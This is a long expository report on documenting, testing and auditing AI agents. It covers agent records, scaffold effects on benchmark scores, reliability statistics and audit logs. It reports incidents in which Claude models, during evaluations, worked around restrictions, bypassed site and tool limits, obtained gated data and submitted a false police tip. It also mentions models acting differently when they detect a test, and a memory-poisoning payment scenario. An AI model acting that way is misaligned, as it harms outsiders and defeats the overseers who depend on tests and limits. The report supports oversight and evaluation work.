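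The index's counts and fields have both changed. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, which announced the index on 20 February 2026, gave 198 fields without public information and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The later paper gives 227 such fields and eight such agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only nine fields from the 2024 edition were kept unchanged, which suggests that even specialists have not settled what to record about an agent. The index's website still showed the 2025 edition in August 2026.

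### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

OpenAI supplies ChatGPT Agent's model and scaffold and hosts the virtual computer it works on, so one company can describe most of the system. According to Staufer and colleagues, the agent's system card covers hallucinations, fairness, hacking ability, autonomy, attempts to get around its safeguards, and the risk of help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. It is the only product in the index that signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where a request came from.

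Even so, OpenAI can document only what it controls. It can't list in advance the websites and accounts a user will involve. Users also ask plain questions and request actions on the web in the same chat window, so they may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

The researchers found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark results for Perplexity's browser agent Comet. Perplexity had published research on defending browser agents against prompt injection, but no safety results for Comet itself. Most of what the public knew about Comet's weaknesses came from outside security researchers.

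Websites also need information about the agents that visit them, even if they have no contract with the developer. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent when it used Amazon's site. For 16 of the 30 products, the researchers found no clear statement of how the agent accesses websites or whether it follows the sites' rules for automated visitors.

HubSpot's Breeze agents best show how information about an agent can be split between companies, so that no single company can write a complete description. A business creates a Breeze agent by filling in the blanks in a prompt template. If a furniture shop sets one up to answer complaints, HubSpot knows the template, the default settings and the protective software around the model. The shop knows what it typed into the blanks, which records the agent may read, what event starts it and whether anyone approves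 the replies. HubSpot's software automatically selects one of OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI knows how it trained that model.

HubSpot's limited view of its customers' deployments looks easier to fix than the shop's inability to inspect the model. Every Breeze agent runs through HubSpot's software, and Staufer and colleagues attribute the limited view to licensing constraints, so HubSpot could record each customer's settings if its contracts were different. But the shop cannot get access to the model through a contract with HubSpot, because the model belongs to OpenAI.

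HubSpot's *Breeze Agents*, a public page on the company's security site, has entries for 14 agents. Each entry includes a brief description, a diagram of how data flow through the model, and a list of three general frameworks for AI risk and security. The list is the same for an agent that writes social media posts and one that answers buyers' questions about prices and discounts, so a customer can't tell from it how HubSpot's precautions for the two differ.

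According to its entry, the Data Agent reads emails and the web as well as a company's internal databases, so text written by outsiders can influence its answers. This complicates the description by Staufer and colleagues, in the index, of Breeze's focus on internal databases as a natural sandbox that limits its outside impact.

Breeze has become harder to document since the index appeared. HubSpot's developer guide explains how to write custom tools and use them across several agents. In September 2026, HubSpot presented a new version of its assistant. The user describes an objective, and the assistant selects specialised agents to carry it out (Gillin, 2026, *HubSpot rebuilds its CRM platform around contextual AI*). A customer who has documented every agent therefore still does not know in advance which of them will handle a particular request.

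### Why a bank's inventory goes out of date

A bank's model inventory normally lists each model's purpose, inputs and outputs, the business lines it supports, its materiality, and its validation and monitoring status. The bank fills in these fields when it registers the model and reviews them periodically. This works well for the credit model.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj explain why several of the fields fail for an agent. The purpose can change when an employee edits the standing instructions without telling the risk managers. The inputs include search results, retrieved documents and other agents' answers, none of which exist when the agent is registered. The outputs include sequences of actions as well as numbers. The validation status can become misleading as soon as the supplier updates the model.

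The model field in an agent's documentation can quickly become wrong. The website builder Ploy made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the default in every customer's workspace on 9 July 2026, the day of its release (Gentile, 2026, *Migrating a production AI agent to GPT-5.6*). In the preceding four months the default had been Claude Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8, so a quarterly review might have missed one of the three models.

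Ploy's engineers found that changing the model also meant changing other components, because their software had become tailored to how Claude filled in the details of tool calls and reused its earlier reasoning. An assessor who saw only a new entry in the model field would not have known about the resulting changes to the scaffold.

Lists of tools have a similar problem. In the public registry of MCP servers, Bharti found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. If a company connects twelve servers chosen at random, and they change independently, the chance that at least one entry changes in a month is

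1 − (1 − 0.119)¹² ≈ 0.78.

A list that was correct on the first of the month has an estimated 78% chance of being out of date by the end of the month. The real figure could be much lower for a company that chooses stable servers, or higher if the live tools change more often than their registry entries.

A bank's inventory needs columns for tools and dependencies. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that adding them cannot fix the inventory, because people would still update them too slowly. They are right about the updating, but their own solution records much the same facts and has software keep them current.

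### Cards, component lists, snapshots and graphs

In governance, an "agent card" is a description of an agent for the people responsible for it, though the term can also mean the file used in the A2A protocol. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) developed a governance card from interviews with ten practitioners and a survey of 370 executives. It lists the agent's owner and developer, its risk assessment, expected behaviour and autonomy level, and the tools and agents it interacts with.

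It also calls for evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. In many companies, an agent works with its creator's access rights. One interviewee in healthcare described an employee with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it with a colleague without that access. The colleague can then see the records by asking the agent. A card that lists only the agent's own permissions would miss this, so the card should also record who may use the agent.

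Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, an AI governance company, and their card is a prototype. Their study shows what practitioners want from such a card but does not test whether it prevents mistakes.

*AGENT-O* (2026) proposes a more formal card for healthcare agents, with a fixed vocabulary that software can process. The card separates a model's role, specification and deployment. In the office agent, the model's role might be to choose the next tool call. The specification is the exact model version, and the deployment is the running copy that answers requests. If the supplier moves the same version to new servers, only the deployment entry changes. If a safeguard passes a request to a weaker model, as with Claude Fable 5, the card can show two specifications in one role.

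*Policy Cards* adds rules that software can read and enforce. The office agent's card might require payments above €5,000 to be approved and accompanied by the approver's name. An auditor can then check the agent's conduct against a definite rule instead of a general description.

A component list is narrower but more detailed. Software companies already use such lists, called software bills of materials, to record the packages in a program and their versions. An agent's list would also cover the model, instructions, tools and data sources. A list with a version number for postmark-mcp would have shown the update from 1.0.15 to 1.0.16, but not that the new version copied every email. When a tool runs on its operator's server, the customer often can't record a version, only the tool's description and the date.

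A versioned snapshot keeps copies of the agent's components where possible, including the text of its instructions and the notes in its memory. Software can calculate a fingerprint for each file, a short code that changes if even one character does. Comparing two fingerprints shows whether the file has changed, but a person or a test still has to establish if the change matters. The provider can also use the snapshot to run the old configuration again, if the supplier still offers the old model.

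A graph shows how agents depend on one another. In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory, software scans the agents' configuration files after every edit and at regular intervals, then draws an arrow from each system to the agents that use its output. If an agent fails validation, the inventory blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly, until someone resolves the problem. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on the failed agent and left the other ten running.

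That result follows from the rule and does not show that the rule works well in a real company. Blocking all six would be excessive if one of them used the failed agent only to format dates. The graph also relies on dependencies that people have declared, so it would not include an outside agent that the office agent discovered during a task, or the tools that the outside agent used.

### A sample record for the office agent

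The record below combines parts of these proposals. In this example, the provider has limited the office agent to invoices and correspondence, and the agent paid one invoice on the morning of Monday 9 November 2026. A fixed field stays the same for as long as the record applies. If it changes, a new record is needed, and possibly a new assessment. A timed field is correct only as of a stated date and hour. A run field can be filled in only from a completed run.

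| Field | Entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Agent number 17; name of the provider | Fixed |
| Intended purpose | Invoices and correspondence; recruitment excluded | Fixed |
| Assessed configuration | Snapshot of 4 May 2026, with test report | Fixed |
| Responsible person | Head of accounts | Timed |
| Users | Six members of the accounts department | Timed |
| Model | Role, exact version and deployment | Timed |
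| Instructions | Full text in the archive, with fingerprint | Timed |
| Scaffold | Version 3.2; stops after 40 steps | Timed |
| Tools | Twelve, each with its description and, where available, its version | Timed |
| Permissions | Two mailboxes and the shared files; payments up to €5,000 without approval | Timed |
| Memory | 214 notes, with a copy in the archive | Timed |
| Data sources | Purchase orders, supplier records, public web | Timed |
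| Other agents | Supplier-checking agent; its model and tools not known | Timed |
| Validation | Passed on 2 November with scaffold 3.2 | Timed |
| Models used | The version that answered at each step | Run |
| Tools called | Six, in order, with their results | Run |
| Outside text | One email from the supplier | Run |
| Agents involved | None | Run |
| Approval and outcome | No approval required; €4,200 paid | Run |

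Only three of the 19 fields are fixed, and of these, only the agent's purpose describes what the agent does. A conventional inventory would treat most of the timed fields as fixed too. The run fields come from the trace, the ordered record of a run.

A timed field should show when software last checked the component, which may be much later than when somebody last edited the entry. If the model field was last checked at 8 a.m. and the payment was made at 11 a.m., the supplier could have updated the model in between. For a payment, the company should therefore save the timed fields again when the run begins and record any changes during the run.

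The entry for the supplier-checking agent states what the company does not know. The AI Agent Index uses separate labels for information that could not be found, features confirmed to be absent, and questions that did not apply. A company's own records need the same distinctions. If the field for other agents is blank, an auditor can't tell whether there are no other agents or nobody looked.

### Cost, secrecy and length

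Some of the companies in Elsayed and Jones's study had thousands of agents, many of them built by non-technical employees. If a company with 2,000 agents spends an hour a year on each record, the work takes 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. Updating every record by hand once a month, at an hour each, takes 24,000 hours a year, or about 14 employees, and by the earlier estimate many of the tool lists will still be wrong by the end of the month.

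Elsayed and Jones therefore want software to fill in the cards from the platforms the agents run on. This should work well for versions, permissions and lists of tools. A person still has to state the agent's purpose, explain why it needs each permission and take responsibility for it. Automatic records also have the same gaps as the systems that supply them, so a card that HubSpot generated for the furniture shop could include the name of the OpenAI model but not an explanation of how it behaves.

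A full record would also help an attacker, because it lists the tools worth compromising and the largest payment that nobody checks. The instructions may contain trade secrets, and the memory and archived emails contain personal data. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they do not justify withholding the record from an auditor.

Fingerprints offer a partial solution. The company gives its customers a fingerprint of the instructions and keeps the text private. In a later dispute, the company shows the text to an auditor, who recalculates the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the text. This fails if the company has deleted the original, because nobody can reconstruct a document from its fingerprint. The company may have to delete the original if it contains personal data.

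A complete record can also be too long to use. The non-empty fields in the AI Agent Index average 14 words, or roughly 520 words per product. That is short enough for anyone choosing an agent to read, but not detailed enough to reproduce a configuration. Elsayed and Jones found that executives use cards to check ownership and overall risk, while developers and security staff need the technical details. One set of data can serve both groups if the software shows each reader only the relevant fields.

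The first page of a document about an agent should list any automatic payments and any switches of model that users aren't told about. Specialists noticed the passage about covert limits in Claude Fable 5's very long system card, but they may never read the documents of a less prominent agent.

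## What a test of an agent covers

A bank tests its credit model on past loans held back from training and later runs the same model file on the same kind of data, so the test covers nearly everything that produces a score. The past loans are already closed, so the test cannot hurt a borrower.

To test the office agent, a tester has to supply a mailbox, a purchase-order database, a payment service and suppliers who answer email, each real or simulated, as well as a folder of old invoices. The tester also has to hold the model version, instructions, permissions and memory constant. If the agent then handles 93 of 100 test invoices correctly, the 93% measures how one configuration performed in one environment, and does not show how much of the success is due to the model.

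Most published results come from benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that the popular agent benchmarks measure what agents can accomplish, but do not by themselves measure how well an agent resists an attacker or keeps to its goal over a long task.

### The same model in different scaffolds

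Researchers led from Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks separately (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). Their paper reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another. Two combinations of model and scaffold differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

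The team also compared scaffolds built for a single benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on software repair and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data.

CORE-Bench Hard later supplied a more dramatic example. In December 2025 the leaderboard's team reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, what happened when an outside researcher replaced their scaffold, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code:

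| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The team then checked Opus 4.5's failures by hand. They found eight tasks where the automatic grading had rejected correct answers, and removed a ninth because nobody could reproduce it any more. The score with Claude Code rose to 95%. Better scaffolding and corrected grading had together added 53 points without any change to the model. Few people would have noticed the grading errors earlier, because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the team built the benchmark.

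The exact scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard imply that it had 45 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 19 with one scaffold and 35 with the other, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.1 appeared to do better with the first scaffold, but this is weaker evidence because the difference was 23 tasks to 19, with one run of each.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, sets out a way to divide such differences. ("Harness" is another word for a scaffold.) In its scheme, the score of model m with scaffold h in a particular run is

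score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average over all models and scaffolds, αₘ is how far the model's average is from μ, and βₕ is the same for the scaffold. The interaction, γₘₕ, is what remains for that pair, and ε is the variation between repeated runs.

For the two Opus models, μ is 53.3%. Opus 4.5 averages 6.7 points more than that, and so does Claude Code. Adding both effects to μ gives a predicted score of 66.7% for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. The actual score was 77.8%, so the interaction is 11.1 points. In this small example, the fit between model and scaffold matters more than either one alone, but with only one run of each pair, the interaction can't be distinguished from chance.

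*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, which were 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the two to four points that papers often present as meaningful progress between models. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), which tested four models with both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, neither scaffold was consistently better. Seed2.1 Pro, for example, did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but better with Claude Code in physics.

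The most relevant experiment for the office agent concerns conduct rules in banking. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) combined four models with five scaffolds and gave each pair the same 156 cases. The scaffolds were a fixed pipeline, a loop in which the model could call tools, one that made the agent search for the bank's policy, one with a long memory, and one with an added reviewer. Averaged over the models, compliance varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% across scaffolds. But qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four models with the reviewer, handling 93.6% of cases correctly, and last when it had to search for the policy, at 82.1%. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the scaffold made no detectable difference. A statistical test of whether the effect of scaffolds differs between models fell just short of the usual threshold, so the paper treats this variation between models as suggestive.

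Other evidence suggests that scaffolds matter much less than models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated both effects across many benchmarks, adjusting for difficulty, and found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. This ratio depends on how weak the weakest model is, but a company usually chooses among models of similar strength. The calculation also estimates one effect for each model and one for each scaffold, so it cannot show that a particular pair works unusually well.

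*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) raises doubt about whether changing the scaffold affects a score more than rerunning the same agent does. No scaffold consistently scored highest on its set of difficult tasks. Some pairs of scaffolds did differ, one by 14 points, but which scaffold scored higher depended on the model. The paper also cites a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Some reported scaffold effects may therefore result from faults in how the testers connected the scaffold.

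How much trouble this causes depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely scaffolds agree when ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.151 for Online Mind2Web, with wide margins of uncertainty for both. The paper recommends using several scaffolds when the aim is to judge the model itself. When the aim is to judge a deployed system, the scaffold is part of that system. A company about to buy the office agent needs a test of the deployed system, run with the company's own settings.

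### The same task, several times

The credit model returns the same score every time it is given the same applicant. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how far agents fall short of this consistency. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the models' temperature to zero to minimise randomness in the choice of words. Results can still vary at that setting, for instance because the load on a server affects how the hardware rounds its arithmetic.

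Their measure of consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five. Consistency was low for all the models. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Across two years of releases, a broader measure of reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster.

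The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order, so an auditor cannot reliably predict the next run from one recorded run. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request, as a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

An average score can hide this variation. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers repeated 50 tasks under unchanged conditions. The results varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. Yet the average score barely changed because improvements on some tasks offset losses on others, even though those improvements wouldn't help a supplier whose payment failed.

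*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. Suppose the office agent prepares a payment list once a week and succeeds in 90% of runs, each independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds eight weeks in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

An agent that runs once a week and succeeds in 90% of runs has less than an even chance of getting through eight weeks without a mistake. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed in 98.7% of runs.

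The 43% figure assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. Suppose instead that the company receives ten equally common kinds of invoice, and the agent always succeeds on nine and always fails on the tenth. Its average success rate is still 90%, but the chance that it succeeds all eight times on a randomly chosen invoice is also 90%. This agent is much easier to manage, because the owner can send the tenth kind of invoice to a person. A test that runs each task once gives both agents the same score, so the owner cannot use it to tell which one the company has.

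Repeating every task is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues had to rely on single runs for most of their results because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. Whether more runs are worth paying for depends partly on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

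### Three hundred runs without a failure

For a serious failure, such as paying a criminal, the owner cares less about the average than about the highest failure rate that the evidence still allows. Suppose a provider runs the office agent 300 times and it never pays the wrong account. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

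(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A test of 300 runs without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of about 1%. (The statisticians' shortcut 3/n gives the same answer here.) If the provider's customers together start 10,000 runs a day, the test result is compatible with up to about 100 wrong payments a day, though the true number could be zero. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

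The provider would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000 runs. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84 each on average, so 30,000 runs at that price would cost about $55,000. The provider would have to pay again whenever a change made the old evidence doubtful.

The test runs must also resemble real work. If the provider tests the agent on 30 invoices ten times each, the 300 runs show a lot about how it handles those 30 but much less about how it will handle others, including any that an attacker deliberately makes different.

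The bound holds only for the configuration tested. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, most of which change prompts, tools or how context is handled. The model can also change during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which hosts models, began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day of its release. OpenRouter, which passes requests to several hosts, could by default send successive calls to copies of a model running at different numerical precisions. A provider could therefore complete all 300 runs without knowing that they had used two different models.

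### Tests with simulated tools

Testers usually simulate an agent's tools, because nobody would let an untested agent make 30,000 real payments. In τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, a program plays an airline passenger while the agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a simulated database. Testers can reset the database after each run and repeat the test as often as their budget allows.

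A simulated test can contain mistakes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents were clearly more accurate on those 26 than on the full set. They also appeared better at judging their own work, because the full test had treated some correct and confident answers as overconfident errors. The benchmark also counted empty responses as successes at one point.

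Kapoor and colleagues discovered another fault only after paying for the runs. A scaffold in the benchmark's official collection included real test questions among its worked examples, so agents that used it had seen some of the answers. The team excluded that scaffold from their results.

Even a simulation without mistakes includes only what its designers thought of. A simulated payment service might accept every transfer immediately, while a real one might send the money but lose the connection before confirming it, so an agent that tried again would pay twice. Rabanser and colleagues made some tools return errors or time out, but they note that these faults cover only part of what agents encounter in practice.

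The other participants are also hard to imitate. Jenkins and colleagues note that agents behave differently when linked to other agents than when evaluated alone. The office agent might handle every reply from a scripted supplier-checking agent and still misinterpret replies from the real agent. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic gives this as a reason for not trusting one of its own sets of scenarios.

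Simulated tools let researchers observe an agent's mistakes without real-world harm. In flight-booking tests, Kapoor and colleagues saw agents charge the wrong credit card. No cardholder lost money, and the researchers found a serious fault that the benchmark's accuracy score does not distinguish from a harmless one.

### Tests on the live internet

Live tools remove some of these gaps. A browser agent tested on the real web encounters slow pages, odd forms and sites that block automated visitors. But websites change, which makes results harder to compare over time. The test's answers may also be online. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents working on a web research benchmark came across the published answers. The larger problem is that an agent under test can affect people who don't know about the test.

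On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that this had happened with Claude. In the four groups of cases it described, Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, or got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations in its report.

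Details of one of the incidents became public because the police discussed it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one of the pages was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about one of the cases. In a separate incident, it submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before the final step.

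Anthropic informed the Philadelphia police of the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and added that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". The tip had been marked as spam.

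Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It may well be right about the damage, but the delay is more concerning. Anthropic learned of a false tip only after 81 days, so it could not have stopped detectives from acting on it before then. The task's design also contributed, because software chose the pages at random. The agent could therefore reach any form on the public web, and no one had to decide whether a murder inquiry's form was suitable for a practice task.

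*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but customers still use Claude on the live web. While the suspension lasts, Anthropic's internal tests will depend on imitations of the live web, where these faults appeared.

Earlier tests had also affected outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. It ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, so the rate may be much lower for a product that has them. Anthropic's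 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four further incidents in which testers had described the environment as a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. Someone should therefore check that a simulated environment is cut off from the internet before testers rely on it.

### What an assessor can still learn

An assessor can test much of the office agent as ordinary software. The €5,000 limit on automatic payments is a rule in the scaffold, so the assessor can send the scaffold requests for €4,999, €5,000 and €5,001 without running the model. If the scaffold enforces the limit correctly, it will do so with any model, provided the agent has no other way to reach the payment service. The assessor can test mailbox access, currency conversion and the recording of approvals in the same way.

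Results for the model alone help a company choose one. If *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* is right that models differ far more than scaffolds, the company can use published scores to rule out weak models and run its own tests only on the few that remain. Separate benchmarks cover some of the attacks that ordinary ones leave out. Syed and colleagues describe one with 1,054 cases of prompt injection. The attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, which is now an old model.

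A realistic environment can then show how the parts work together. For the office agent, a tester could copy a month of real mail, replace the personal data, and add a duplicate invoice and a message with false bank details. An imitation payment service would record each transfer and occasionally lose the connection after accepting one. The tester would run every task several times and reword some of the requests. If the agent pays the false account even once, the company knows this configuration can make that mistake and can fix the agent before any real money is sent. Passing every run is much less conclusive, because the agent may still have faults that the tests didn't trigger.

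The records of an agent's runs contain a lot of useful information that its score doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search 1,634 of these records for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the test itself may have caused some of the failures. Agents that checked their answers were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and easier tasks may leave more room for checking. Still, the office agent's developer could try adding a check, such as having the agent reread the account number before each payment.

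*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting pass marks before the runs begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. It lists the measures to report, including success across repeated runs, attempts at prohibited actions and how many of them the controls blocked, the severity of errors, and the time the agent takes to return to a safe state. It keeps these measures separate because a combined score, such as Rath's stability index, can hide a serious fault.

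After the simulated tests, the company can introduce live tools gradually. The agent might first read real mail without being able to send any, and then make one-euro payments to an account the company owns. These steps would expose faults in the real payment service at almost no cost. The company would still need evidence from real use to learn how suppliers and criminals respond when the agent writes to them.

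## Reconstructing what an agent did and who was responsible

Tests can show that the office agent is capable of paying the wrong account. If it does so with real money, the company has to find out how it happened. Suppose that one Friday the agent pays €4,200 for an invoice from Harlow Ltd into an account that isn't Harlow's. The amount is below the €5,000 limit, so nobody approved the payment. Two weeks later, Harlow's bookkeeper asks where the money is.

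### Traces, logs and written reasoning

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, steps, tool calls, results and approvals in one run. A shortened trace of the Harlow payment might look like this:

| Step | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Accounts clerk, 10:02: pay this week's invoices |
| 2 | Memory read | Note saved on Monday from a web page: Harlow has a new account |
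| 3 | Mail search | Harlow's invoice for €4,200, with the old account number |
| 4 | Purchase-order lookup | Order found; the price matches |
| 5 | Permission check | Below the limit; no approval required |
| 6 | Payment | €4,200 to the new account; confirmed by the bank |

An ordinary software log records the events in one program, so the payment service's log would contain step 6 and the mail server's log step 3. Those two entries might be enough to reconstruct what a conventional accounting program did, because its code shows the steps in between. The agent's trace has to include the text that the model received before it requested the payment, because that text links the note in step 2 to the payment in step 6.

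Many models also write out their reasoning before they request a tool call. Suppose the reasoning before step 6 reads "The account number matches our supplier records." The trace contains no lookup of those records, so the statement has no basis. But even reasoning with no false statements would not prove what caused the payment, because the scaffold carries out the tool call without checking that it follows from the reasoning. The model could mention only the invoice and still take the account number from the note. An investigator can use written reasoning as a lead, then look for other evidence.

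Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, distinguish interpretability, a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision, from explainability, the techniques that make a model's workings understandable. A common technique estimates how much each input to the credit model, such as income or debts, contributed to the score. Researchers developed most of these techniques for static models. One of them might show that the note influenced the last model call in the Harlow run, but it would not explain why the agent had saved that note on Monday. Zhu and colleagues therefore want explanations to cover the whole system, including its planning, memory and tools.

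### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent's records must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. In the paper, a verdict covers an action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on a separate condition.

Action recoverability means that the record includes the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. The Harlow run has four tool calls, counting the memory read. Suppose an auditor needs five facts about each call: the tool, the details of the request, the result, the time and the permission decision. A log that records only the tool and the time of each call covers 100% of the actions but only 40% of the required facts. The auditor would know that the agent made a payment on Friday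 morning, but not who received it.

Lifecycle coverage concerns the parts of a run around those actions, such as retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers. If Harlow had sent two invoices for €4,200, the agent might have tried to pay €8,400, been stopped by the limit, and then made two separate payments. A record of only the successful payments would look normal. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools rarely record such phases. They also note that when a phase is missing from the record, it may not have happened or the software may not have recorded it. Markers at the start and end of each phase could resolve this ambiguity.

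Policy checkability means that software can determine from the record whether the agent followed a rule. Suppose the company's rule is to pay only into the account in its supplier records. To check the Harlow payment, an auditor needs the number of the account that received the money and the number that was on file that Friday. If the second number is missing, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", whatever else the log contains. The condition covers only rules that software can test, which excludes instructions such as "Be careful with unfamiliar suppliers".

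Attributing responsibility requires a record that connects the payment to everyone and everything that contributed to it. The chain runs from the clerk through the office agent and its memory to the payment service, and it includes the web page behind the note. Even a complete chain does not determine who bears the loss, which depends on contracts and the companies' legal roles.

Evidence integrity is about whether someone could have changed the record afterwards. The paper has four levels, from no protection to a log that only accepts additions, then a log whose entries are linked by digital fingerprints, and finally a signed log that outsiders can verify. In a linked log, the fingerprint of entry i is

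hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the function that calculates fingerprints. If someone edits the account number in step 6, the fingerprint of that entry and all later ones no longer match. But a person who controls the entire log could recalculate every fingerprint after the edit. This is why the log also needs a signature made with a key that person doesn't hold, or a copy of the latest fingerprint kept by an outsider.

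Without integrity, the other four conditions can only appear to hold. The paper argues that all five are necessary, but it does not formally prove that they are sufficient or explain how much of each is enough. A company might reasonably demand complete records of payments but accept gaps in records of calendar searches.

### Three kinds of evidence

Nian and colleagues support their case with a scan of public software, a test of a recording tool and experiments on missing logs. They developed all three tools they used and did not fully audit any one system.

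The scan looked for security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical, but only 134 were in its highest confidence category. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from a language model without checking it. According to the paper, projects with such basic faults are therefore unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not assess the projects' records or cover any commercial products.

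The recording tool, Aegis, is more directly useful. It sits between the model and the agent's tools, examines each requested call, and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It then writes a signed and linked record of the decision. Aegis works with 14 agent frameworks. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay.

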